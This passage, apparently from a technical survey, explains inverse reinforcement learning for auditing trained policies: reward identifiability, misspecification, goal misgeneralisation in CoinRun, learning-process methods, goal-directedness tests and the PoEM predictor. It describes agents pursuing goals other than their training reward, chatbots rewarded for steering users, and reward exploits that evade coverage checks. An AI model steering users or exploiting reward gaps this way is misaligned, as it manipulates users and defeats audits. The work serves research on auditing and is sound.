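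These are worst cases. An analyst who fits a few sensible components or keeps her rewards small will rarely end up with 101 and −100, but her protection comes from the restriction she chose, not from the data. She also needs some protection to predict behaviour under new conditions, as in Rawat and Rust's Danish car-tax example.

For a chatbot, the prompt-only term $g(x)$ is an ambiguity of this sort. It is harmless in single exchanges, since the model doesn't choose what people ask. In a long conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt and influences what the user asks next. A developer who used the recovered reward to train a model over entire conversations would reward it for steering users towards prompts with a high $g(x)$, although the original behaviour contained no information about $g$.

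Rolland and colleagues work out when a reward can safely be transferred to a new environment even though it is not identifiable. Transfer is safe if an agent's behaviour in the new environment would rule out none of the rewards that fit the behaviour already observed, because all of those rewards then lead to the right policy there. For this to hold, adding the new environment to their matrix must raise its rank by exactly the number of states, which is just enough to determine the new agent's value function.

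One experiment used a grid with wind, an exogenous variable that pushes the agent one cell in the direction it blows. The reward was never identifiable, and after observing agents from four different wind distributions, adding a fifth gave no new information. But the reward recovered from those four agents produced the right policy for wind distributions that none of them had experienced. Another experiment modelled a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied independently of its decisions. Observing two firms gave a matrix of rank 552, where identification required 799, but the recovered reward still transferred to a third firm with far more volatile productivity. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment made the weights fully identifiable, and the recovered weights matched the true values of 1, 1 and −1.

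Transfer between discount factors can also be safe. If an environment has an action whose transition matrix commutes with those of all other actions, observing agents with two different discount factors is enough to predict the behaviour of an agent with any third. An environment where a robot can always stay put meets this condition.

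## What if the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong?

The identifiability results all require the observer's model of behaviour to be correct. If the model is wrong, or misspecified, her estimate usually still converges as data accumulate, but to the wrong reward. She can then end up with a single wrong reward and a narrow error bar, instead of the too many candidates that an ambiguous reward would leave her.

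Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a parcel it can deliver at once, worth 1, and a parcel it can deliver ten steps later, worth 2. The robot is Boltzmann-rational with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the far parcel's discounted value is $2 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.70, and it picks the near parcel 57.5% of the time. An analyst wrongly assumes that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and knows everything else except the far parcel's value. Her estimate of that value converges to $0.70/0.99^{10}$, or about 0.77, so she concludes that the far parcel is worth less than the near one, although it is worth twice as much. Her 95% interval would typically run from 0.33 to 1.21 after 100 choices and from 0.73 to 0.81 after 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true value of 2, and more data makes her more confident in the wrong estimate.

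Observing the policy with the far parcel at a different distance can help reveal the error. If the parcel were only one step away, the same analyst would estimate its value at 1.82 instead of 0.77. The parcel can't have both values, so she would learn that something in her model is wrong. But she notices the contradiction only because she assumed that a parcel's value doesn't depend on its distance. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward, whatever discount factor the analyst assumes. With an unrestricted reward function, she could give the parcel a different value at each distance and fit the data perfectly.

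### Which errors each behavioural model tolerates

Skalse and Abate work out exactly how an agent can depart from each standard model without making the inferred reward wrong. They consider an analyst with unlimited data and ask whether every reward she might infer agrees with the true one. Agreement can mean that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same best policies.

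| Assumed model | Departures that leave the ranking of policies right | Departures that leave the best policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A different $\lambda$ | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A different $\alpha$ | No simple description |

The optimality model tolerates no error, because it treats every mistake as a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, a wrong $\lambda$ only rescales the inferred reward, but any other departure from Boltzmann rationality makes the ranking wrong for at least one reward.

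Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model matters much less if the analyst only needs the best policies. For example, an agent that explores by acting at random 10% of the time will, given two actions, take the better one 95% of the time, whether the worse one would delay it by a second or drain its battery. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\lambda = 1$ infers a difference in value of log 19, or about 2.9, in both cases. She correctly identifies the better action but misjudges how much better it is. If the agent maximises causal entropy, she can misidentify the better action too, because the agent may prefer a slightly worse option that leaves it more choices later.

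None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition function, however small. The reason is the same as for transfer between environments. Skalse and Abate prove that, with either mistake, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be below 0.5 on the STARC scale. This applies to every behavioural model in which potential shaping or redistribution of the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so a more realistic model of the agent would probably have the same weakness.

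Restricting the reward can help here too. Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action, and potential shaping is also impossible if it rewards just one transition. The analyst may then be able to tolerate small errors, provided the true reward has the restricted form. Neither error arises for a language model whose whole response counts as one action.

The observed policy itself may also contain small errors, such as those from estimating it with finite samples. These lead to small errors in the inferred reward only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies, and no continuous behavioural model has this property. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\lambda = 1$ has two actions, and one is better by 0.02. The agent takes that action 50.5% of the time. If the action were worse by 0.02, the agent would take it 49.5% of the time.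 The two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum, but the policies differ by only one percentage point.

Skalse and Abate prove that requiring a minimum size isn't enough to exclude rewards this small, because a large shaping term can make any reward as big as required without changing behaviour. But this result describes a worst case, and strong preferences are much safer to infer than weak ones. If the agent takes one action 90% of the time and the analyst measures 89%, her estimate of the difference in value is off by only about 5%.

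### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

An analyst who doesn't trust any standard behavioural model might try to learn the model from the data, along with the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this can't work without further assumptions. In the paper, the behavioural model is a *planner*, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ explains an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The analyst sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$.

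For any reward at all, some planner completes the explanation. These four explanations fit the delivery robot equally well:

- It is rewarded for deliveries and plans sensibly.
- Its reward is always zero, and its planner returns this policy for every reward.
- It gets 1 for whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
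- It is penalised for deliveries, and its planner makes every choice as badly as a sensible planner would make it well.

Watching the robot in more environments doesn't help, because all four explanations predict the same policy in every environment. As a result, an assistant given the policy but no information about the planner can't rule out rewards under which its own actions do at least half as much harm as the worst possible actions.

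The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$, so a program for any pair that explains $\pi$ can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. But the zero-reward explanation needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines, as does the one that gives 1 for whatever the robot does. Both are about as simple as an explanation can be. The negated explanation only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so we can't use simplicity to choose between those two either.

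One conjecture is that, for humans, the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones because it would have to include every bias and its exact strength. For example, it would have to quantify an effect found in one experiment, where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

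The conjecture is less plausible for a trained network. The training code, the data and a short reward function may well be the shortest description of its billions of parameters. The true explanation would then be among the simplest, but the degenerate ones can reuse the same code to produce the policy, so they differ from it in length by only a few lines. We therefore can't use simplicity to choose between the true reward, zero and the true reward's negative.

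### What an auditor knows about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring human preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable planning, which observation alone can't supply. An auditor of an AI system may not need these assumptions, because the planner is the training code, which she can read. If the code makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, she can rule out planners that minimise reward or ignore it. If she also has the starting network, the data and the random seeds, she can run the code with any candidate reward and compare the resulting policy with the real one.

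Modelling the actual training process is difficult because each candidate reward needs a full training run. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention this as a possible behavioural model and call it intractable to compute. Most methods instead use a formula for the policy that training should produce, and real policies differ from the formula's predictions in several ways.

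Training may stop early. Consider a simple policy that stores a separate score $\theta_y$ for each response $y$ and gives it a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. One step of gradient ascent on the expected reward $J$ changes each score by

$$\Delta \theta_y = \eta\, \pi(y)\big(R(y) - J\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Two responses may earn the same above-average reward, but if one has a probability of 10% and the other 0.1%, the score of the first rises 100 times as much. An auditor who applied the closed form after that step would infer a bonus 100 times as large for the common response. In a real network, responses share parameters, which changes the numbers but doesn't bring an early policy to the optimum.

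A network with limited capacity may be unable to represent the best policy. If a robot can't tell coins from bolts, it will pick up both, and an analyst who can tell them apart will infer a reward for bolts. Exploration noise adds mistakes at a fixed rate, which makes every choice look equally important, as with the earlier agent that acts at random 10% of the time.

An auditor with the wrong reference policy can mistake habits from before reward training for effects of the reward. In the earlier goblin example, the true reward difference was 1 and the reference model gave the goblin answer with probability 0.1. Suppose the auditor only has an older checkpoint, from before the developers fine-tuned the model on examples that happened to contain goblins, and this checkpoint gave the goblin answer with probability 0.01. She would infer a reward difference of 2.2, and more than half of it would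 come from the fine-tuning, which involved no reward.

With enough computing power, running the exact training code would account for all four departures. But any two rewards that gave the same scores throughout training would have produced the same network, even if they differ in situations that never came up. The auditor can't tell from the training process which reward the finished policy will follow in those situations.

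### When the training reward and the pursued goal come apart

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this problem with CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game that generates a new level each time. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level and reaching it ended the episode, so a reward for reaching the end of the level would have given the same scores.

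The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable locations. The trained agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a reward other than the one it was trained on. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The coin still had some influence on the agent trained without any such levels, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

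*Goal misgeneralisation* describes the goal an agent appears to pursue, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the end wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "move right".

The algorithm used to train the agent also produced a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So one training run with one reward left the agent's policy and the critic with different substitutes for the coin.

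Other environments gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An IRL method would reasonably give keys a positive weight, but the training reward gave nothing for collecting them.

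Later work repeated the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin at the far right typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes the same failure in a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. It also describes an agent that kept learning from the changed levels, without any reward information there, and generalised correctly.

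The reward an IRL analyst infers depends on which levels they use. On the training levels, "coin collected" and "end reached" always have the same total, so no method can separate their weights. On the changed levels, the behaviour would support a positive weight for moving right and almost none for the coin. As with the goblins, these weights describe the policy well but are a poor estimate of the training reward.

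### Inferring the reward from the learning process

Unfinished training is a problem for methods that assume the policy is optimal, so some researchers model the learner instead of the finished policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that the observer sees a series of policies from the same training run. It gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit. Her early laps include mistakes and dangerous situations that an expert would avoid, so they show more than an expert's laps about which states are good and which are bad.

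Their method, LOGEL, assumes that each update follows the gradient of the expected return. The reward is again a weighted sum, so the return is $w \cdot \mu$ and the update to the policy's parameters $\theta_t$ is linear in the unknown weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta_t\, M_t\, w.$$

Each column of $M_t$ is the gradient of one feature expectation with respect to the parameters. In other words, it shows which parameter changes would produce more deliveries, more steps or more coins. The analyst looks for the combination that best matches the changes that actually happened. Least squares gives

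$$\hat{w} = \Big(\sum_t \eta_t^2\, M_t^\top M_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \eta_t\, M_t^\top (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t).$$

The observer never has to solve the forward problem or assume that the learner performs well. The method depends on the learner still having room to improve, because at an optimum the gradient of the return is zero and the parameters stop changing.

This calculation requires the policy parameters, the learning rates and the gradients. If the observer has only trajectories, LOGEL first fits a policy to each stage of learning by imitating the recorded actions. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the weights. Doubling every weight and halving every learning rate gives the same updates, so without further information she can learn only the ratios between weights. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more trajectories per policy. Watching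 more learning steps can't remove the error caused by poorly estimated gradients, but they report that this error did not affect the recovered weights in their simulated experiments.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum and represents it with a neural network. It assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a small and known learning rate. The observer sees all states and actions but not the policy's parameters. The main difficulty is that the policy keeps changing, so the observer may have only one trajectory from each version.

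They solve this by grouping consecutive trajectories into bundles and fitting one policy to each bundle. The reward network then learns to predict rewards that would explain the change in parameters from one fitted policy to the next. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. Their error bound reflects this trade-off: as the bundle grows, one term shrinks and two increase. They report that the method learned the reward effectively on simple motion-planning problems.

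Both methods make an assumption about how each training step works instead of where training ends, and this assumption can also be wrong. Many deep learning systems use optimisers that rescale the update separately for each parameter, so the change doesn't point along the gradient. In the 2024 method, the fitted policy may also have a different structure from the original, and a gradient step in one network generally doesn't correspond to a gradient step in another. A developer with saved checkpoints and the optimiser's code could avoid most of these errors by modelling the exact update.

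However, watching the learning process doesn't resolve every ambiguity. On the delivery robot's three routes, coins are determined by deliveries and steps, so the three columns of $M_t$ are linearly dependent and the weights stay unidentifiable. In the original CoinRun levels, the columns for "coin collected" and "end reached" would be identical. The learner would have made the same updates under either reward, so even a perfect record of them can't distinguish the two rewards.

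### Does every policy have a reward worth attributing?

All of these methods assume that the policy has a reward to find. A sceptic could reply that the CoinRun agent doesn't have a goal. Perhaps it just learned to press "right" and to jump when something is in the way. That habit would also explain why it ignored the coin and ran through the permeable wall, so we wouldn't need to assume a reward for being further right.

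The dispute over what counts as an agent is older than deep learning. Some authors count a thermostat as an agent, while others think it only behaves like one in some respects. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, see a similar disagreement in arguments about language models. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and ask which systems can be described this way.

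One approach represents a system by its policy, which gives a distribution over actions after any sequence of sensor readings. An observer proposes an imaginary environment that responds to actions with sensor readings and sometimes sends a hidden success signal. The environment stands for the system's supposed beliefs and the signal for its supposed goal. The description is permissible if the policy maximises the probability of at least one success.

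Every system has a permissible description, though it may be trivial. If success is impossible whatever the system does, then every policy is optimal. A stricter test requires a goal and environment for which the observed policy is the only optimum. Without limits on memory or other cognitive resources, all deterministic policies pass this test and no others do. A language model that samples its words at random would fail. The entropy and KL terms in IRL avoid the problem because they can make a random policy the unique optimum, but the randomness then comes from the penalty that the analyst assumed.

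Most systems also have many permissible descriptions. In ordinary IRL, the environment is known and only the reward is missing, but here the observer can vary both in her description. She could describe the CoinRun agent as pursuing the end of the level, or as pursuing the coin while believing that coins are always at the end and failing to recognise them anywhere else. Even if she knows how the game works, she doesn't know how the network represents it, so behaviour on these levels can't settle whether the goal or the belief is wrong.

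Checking whether the attributed beliefs change sensibly over time doesn't narrow the choice of description much. McGregor and colleagues prove that, without such resource limits, any permissible description stays permissible if the observer updates the beliefs by a version of Bayes' rule. Oddly, the update assumes that success hasn't happened yet, even though the system can't observe whether it has and the assumption may be false.

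The existence of a fitting reward is therefore weak evidence that a policy pursues anything. Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires a goal-directed explanation to account for the trajectories better than a reward-free one. A reward of 1 for whatever the policy does would fit the delivery robot perfectly, but the auditor could write it down only if she already knew what the robot does in every situation. She would learn something new from three reward weights that correctly predicted how often the robot takes route B after she removes the coin.

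## How can each candidate reward be tested against observed trajectories?

At least three sets of weights reproduce the delivery robot's 60/30/10 split exactly. The true coin weight is 0.31, but −0.49 and −1.18 fit just as well if the other two weights shift to compensate. More runs in the same room can't show which set is correct. But each set also predicts what the robot will do in rooms where nobody has watched it yet, and observing it there can show that a prediction is wrong.

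### A test in five steps

1. Write down the candidates before collecting the test data. A candidate is a reward together with a behavioural model, including its discount factor and noise level, because a reward alone predicts nothing. The list should also contain a model that copies behaviour without using any reward, and an option for "none of these".
2. Work out the policy that each candidate implies, by solving for it in a small environment or by training a new policy in a large one.
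3. Search for situations in which those policies behave differently.
4. Collect fresh trajectories there.
5. Compare the probabilities that the candidates assigned to the fresh trajectories.

The reason for writing the list first is a simple fact about likelihood ratios. Suppose candidate A is true and candidate B is false. Averaged over the data that A produces, the ratio of their likelihoods is

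$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P_A}\left[\frac{P_B(\xi)}{P_A(\xi)}\right] = \sum_\xi P_A(\xi)\, \frac{P_B(\xi)}{P_A(\xi)} \leq 1.$$

If the analyst fixes the candidates before seeing the data, the ratio of a false candidate's likelihood to the true one's averages at most 1. Since this ratio is never negative, it can reach 1,000 at most one time in a thousand. With twenty false candidates, the chance that any of them beats the true one by a factor of 1,000 is still at most 2%. These bounds don't hold if the analyst invents candidates after seeing the data, because she can always write down one that fits.

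To find situations where the predictions differ, she can start from the component totals. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this for rewards learned from preferences. For two trajectories with totals $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, each weight vector $w$ that still fits the data gives a return difference $w \cdot (\Phi_1 - \Phi_2)$. If the difference is positive for some of these vectors and negative for others, the pair is contested, and learning which trajectory is preferred will rule out some of the vectors. Because the method draws the totals at random from their feasible ranges, in pairs that differ in at most two components, many of its trajectories could never happen. This doesn't matter when someone only has to say which description sounds better, but an auditor has to build the situation and put the trained policy in it.

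Amin and Singh search over environments. Their greedy rule for choosing the next maze takes too much computation to apply exactly, so they sample some mazes and some rewards that fit the data so far, and choose the best maze from the sample. They also distinguish ambiguity that a further experiment could remove, such as uncertainty about the robot's coin weight, from ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the choice of units for the reward.

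### A room that separates the coin weights

The contested pair for the robot consists of two deliveries of equal length, one of which passes a coin. Deliveries and steps cancel, so the return difference is just the coin weight $w_c$. The auditor builds a new room with these two routes. The Boltzmann model with $\lambda = 1$ predicts that the robot takes the coin route with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_c}},$$

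which is 58%, 38% or 24% for the three coin weights. She then watches 100 runs, and the robot takes the coin route in 58 of them. Each candidate's log-likelihood is $58 \log p + 42 \log(1 - p)$.

| Candidate | Predicted share on the coin route | Log-likelihood | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin weight 0.31 | 58% | −68.0 | 0 |
| Coin weight −0.49 | 38% | −76.2 | 8.2 |
| Coin weight −1.18 | 24% | −95.2 | 27.2 |
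| Reward-free imitator | 33% | −80.7 | 12.7 |
| None of these | Any share, all equally likely | −70.1 | 2.1 |

The gaps are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gap of 8.2 nats means the data are about 3,550 times as probable with a coin weight of 0.31 as with one of −0.49. The candidate with a weight of −1.18 fits the data too poorly to remain under consideration.

The result also gives estimates of the other two weights. The 58% share gives a coin weight of $\log(58/42)$, or about 0.32. Putting this into the two equations from the original room gives −0.51 for a step and 2.81 for a delivery, close to the true −0.50 and 2.79. With 100 runs, the 95% interval for the coin weight goes from about −0.07 to 0.72, which puts the step weight between −0.71 and −0.31. Only the coin interval includes zero, so the experiment establishes that the robot dislikes walking, but not quite that it likes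 coins. A robot indifferent to coins would take each route half the time, and the data are only 3.6 times as likely under a coin weight of 0.31 as under 0. The auditor would need about 700 runs to expect evidence against indifference as strong as the evidence she already has against a coin weight of −0.49.

She should also put the coin on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half. If it were always on the left, a robot that turned left 58% of the time regardless of where the coin was would produce the same data.

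### A reward-free imitator and "none of these"

The imitator in the table copies the robot's habits. In the original room, when the robot delivered its parcel, it took the coin-free route twice as often as the route with the coin. The imitator therefore predicts that the robot will take the coin route in 33% of deliveries in the new room. This prediction fails because the coin route in the original room was also two steps longer, and the imitator doesn't separate the effect of the coin from the effect of the extra steps.

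A better imitator would be a network trained by behavioural cloning, that is, directly on the recorded actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behavioural cloning searches a class of policies, whereas IRL searches a class of rewards and accepts only the policies that those rewards imply. If no reward in the class yields the observed behaviour, the IRL problem is misspecified, and a cloned policy may predict better. Including an imitator on the list gives the auditor a chance to notice the misspecification.

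The "none of these" option in the table treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely in advance and averages the likelihood over all of them. It can't be very wrong, but its predictions are never precise. In this test its log-likelihood is only 2.1 nats below the best candidate's, a likelihood ratio of about 8. The 100 runs therefore give strong evidence for 0.31 over −0.49 but only modest evidence that any of the listed rewards is right.

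Suppose the robot had taken the coin route 85 times. The weight of 0.31 would then score about 30 nats higher than −0.49, but "none of these" would score 15 nats higher still, a ratio of about 3 million. Without that option, the auditor would have reported a wrong weight with very high confidence.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares reward-driven and reward-free explanations of a trajectory in a small grid with four coloured balloons. The reward-driven explanation is an "agent" that heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The reward-free explanation is a "device" that follows a fixed rule mapping its last move and the kind of cell in front of it to its next move. There are about $10^{14}$ such rules. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates it as the trajectory unfolds.

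Having $10^{14}$ rules doesn't guarantee that the device explanation wins, because each rule gets only a tiny share of the starting probability. For example, a path might go ten steps straight towards a balloon, with each step being the only best move and each taken in the same local situation. The formulas give this path a probability of 1 in 286 under the device explanation and at least 1 in 44 under the agent explanation, which favours the agent explanation by at least 6.5 to 1. The device explanation would be favoured for something that simply follows the walls.

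Orseau and colleagues assume that every trajectory comes from one of the two classes, so a system that fits neither still receives two probabilities that add up to 1. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that they tested the method only in small gridworlds.

Another test measures how much better a candidate reward predicts the policy's actions than random guessing does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a utility function, finds the noise level at which it best predicts the observed policy, and subtracts the score of a uniformly random policy from the score of that best prediction. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 nats per decision and random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is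 0.19, out of a maximum of 0.69. Because the noise level is fitted, doubling the utility doesn't change the score. If the noise level were fixed, the doubled utility would look like a better explanation of a mouse that always reaches the cheese.

For the robot, this score measures how much the coin matters. Assuming that the robot likes coins improves the prediction in the new room by only 0.013 nats per run. The score doesn't show whether the robot seeks or avoids the coin, because MacDermott and colleagues give the maximum score to a policy that avoids the cheese as reliably as another would seek it. All three coin weights would get the same score, since rescaling and flipping the sign turns any of them into any other. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would correct this. An auditor can also set the noise level in advance, as in the table.

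### What a good fit can and cannot show

Held-out data is usually a random subset of the recorded runs. Testing on it guards against overfitting but doesn't separate equivalent rewards. In the robot's original room, the best possible average log-likelihood is −0.90 per run, and every weight vector on the line of solutions achieves it, as does an imitator that only records the three shares. To separate the candidates, the held-out runs have to come from a situation where the candidates predict different behaviour.

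Matching feature expectations is an even weaker check in the original room. Maximum entropy adjusts the weights until the averages match, so a match on the training data shows only that the fitting finished. A match in the new room is informative because the candidates predict different averages there (0.58, 0.38 and 0.24 coins per run). But averages can agree while the behaviour differs, as with the fleet of robots that each kept to one route. The check also covers only the components that somebody thought to list.

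Forward verification goes further by training a new policy on the recovered reward and comparing its behaviour with the original's. If the two match, the recovered reward is sufficient to produce that behaviour with that training procedure, but the original policy may have been trained on a different reward. For example, a coin weight of −1.18, with the matching weights for deliveries and steps, would pass this test in the original room.

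Some rewards pass this test without explaining the policy's behaviour. Under maximum causal entropy, an analyst can set $R(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the observed policy. For a language model, she can use $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Ideal training on either reward returns exactly the observed policy, because the reward is just that policy rewritten as a reward. Forward verification is therefore informative only if the reward has far fewer parameters than the policy, or if the comparison covers situations not used to infer the reward.

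A mismatch is also ambiguous, because the recovered reward may be wrong or the new training run may have gone differently. If the auditor has a known reward, she can train two policies on it with different random seeds and measure how much they differ. The new policy passes if it differs from the original by no more than that amount. She should also start from the same reference policy as the original developer, since habits from before reward training affect the result. She should compare actions as well as scores, because two policies can earn the same reward in different ways.

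Changing the environment can separate some rewards whose predictions have been identical so far, but not all. The docking reward and the wrong-turn penalty for the robot in the corridor differ only by potential shaping, so no room can provide a test that distinguishes them as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Testing a finished policy in a changed environment also mixes two questions, what the policy pursues and what reward it was trained on, because the policy hasn't trained there. An analyst who knew the CoinRun agent's exact training reward would have wrongly predicted that it would go to the coin wherever it was. The failed prediction refutes the claim that the policy pursues coins, but not the claim that its developers trained it with a reward for reaching them. To test the training reward, an auditor has to retrain the policy in the changed environment, which requires the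 developer's help.

### Predicting a policy without training it

Training a new policy for each candidate mixture soon takes a lot of compute. Five components with four possible weights each already give 1,024 mixtures. Hamidieh and colleagues use PoEM to predict the result of training on a new reward. It avoids most of these runs by combining "expert" policies, each trained on a single reward.

When generating text, PoEM computes the probability of the next token from the reference model and the experts:

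$$\log \pi_{\text{PoEM}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_k \alpha_k\, \ell_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of reward $k$ in the mixture, $\ell_k$ is the log-ratio of expert $k$ for this token, and $\gamma$ is an overall strength. The closed form applies to whole responses, so the token-by-token version is an approximation. Hamidieh and colleagues compared the two in six settings, and the exact version was slightly further from the trained model than the approximation in every one.

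The strength $\gamma$ would be 1 if training followed the closed form exactly. But when training discards the reward's scale, the weighted average of the experts' log-ratios is too small, because unrelated changes partly cancel. With four unrelated experts of equal weight, the average is half as large as each expert's log-ratio, and setting $\gamma = 2$ corrects for this.

Most of the tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each mixture, the researchers also trained a real policy and measured how much of its gain in reward PoEM recovered. PoEM recovered 78 to 108% for mixtures of learned reward models. For mixtures of simple programmed rewards, such as formality or readability, it recovered 83 to 100% after adjusting $\gamma$. The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with a new seed on nine of those mixtures. The second run had the same median error as PoEM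 but a smaller error on six of the nine.

The predictions also captured trade-offs. When the reward favoured both correct answers to maths problems and short responses, PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 percentage points or 88 tokens.

Policies that earned the same reward did not always behave the same way. Hamidieh and colleagues compared behaviour by dividing the KL divergence from the trained policy to PoEM's prediction by the divergence from the trained policy to the reference model. A value below 1 means that the prediction is closer to the trained policy than the reference model is. The median was 0.24 for programmed rewards with GRPO, and 0.29 and 0.58 for two groups of reward models. With DPO it was 1.05, so the typical prediction was slightly further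 from the trained policy than the reference model was, even though these predictions earned most of the reward. An auditor who compared only the rewards would have missed this difference.

For a reward outside the list, PoEM fits the weights $\alpha$ by regression on the experts' log-ratios. The coverage score on fresh responses is

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\sum (\tilde{r} - \hat{r})^2}{\sum \tilde{r}^2},$$

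where $\tilde{r}$ is the centred reward and $\hat{r}$ its prediction. The researchers removed each expert in turn and predicted it from the others. They counted a reward as covered if its score exceeded 0.3 or, for the ten reward models, if a variant of the score exceeded the median.

| Experts | Recovery, covered | Recovery, not covered | Closer than reference, covered | Closer than reference, not covered |
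|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programmed rewards, GRPO | 55% | 22% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 11 |
| 20 programmed rewards, DPO | 69% | 29% | 3 of 9 | 0 of 11 |
| 10 reward models, PPO | 60% | 43% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Only 3 of the 23 covered predictions failed on both counts, recovering less than half the gain and ending no closer than the reference model, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones. Raising $\gamma$ did not fix the uncovered failures, because the experts lacked the direction in which training had moved the policy. But coverage isn't comparable across groups of experts. In a group of four reward models that largely agreed with one another, all the coverage scores were below 0.12, yet PoEM recovered 56 to 83% of the gain.

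The prediction can be very accurate when the experts are well chosen. Five experts trained on small reward models predicted the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to the trained policy than the policy from a second training run was.

An auditor could compose a policy for each candidate mixture and score the observed responses with it, although Hamidieh and colleagues did not test this use. They also did not test whether PoEM predicts unintended effects, and their analysis gives a reason for concern. Suppose the composed policy gives some exploit a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reward for it is $10\beta$ higher than the regression predicts. Training would make the exploit $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to other responses, raising its probability to 69%. A sample of 1,800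 responses would most likely not contain the exploit, and the coverage score would then be as high as if the exploit didn't exist.

### Policies vary along fewer directions than their rewards

Hamidieh and colleagues found that their twenty GRPO policies varied along only about half as many directions as the rewards. They measured this with the *effective rank*, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. For twenty quantities, it ranges from 1 if they are all copies of one quantity to 20 if they are unrelated and have equal variance. The policies had a lower effective rank than the rewards even though the changes to the networks' parameters were nearly unrelated to one another.

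If training had followed the closed form, there would be no gap. Each expert's log-ratio would equal its reward divided by $\beta$, apart from a term for the prompt, and the researchers had removed that term and the differences in scale. So the trained policies depart systematically from the closed form. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning pushes a model in certain directions whatever the reward, the reference model has only a few behaviours that are easy to strengthen, or different rewards favour the same behaviours.

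With the ten reward models, the other nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in the one left out, but the other nine *policies* explained 88% of the variation in its policy. An auditor who left the tenth reward off her list could therefore reproduce most of the tenth policy's behaviour with a mixture of the wrong rewards. She would see a good fit and several weights estimated with high confidence, none of them on the reward the developer used. Comparing the rewards' scores on a set of texts would greatly overstate how easily she could distinguish the rewards by observing the trained policies.

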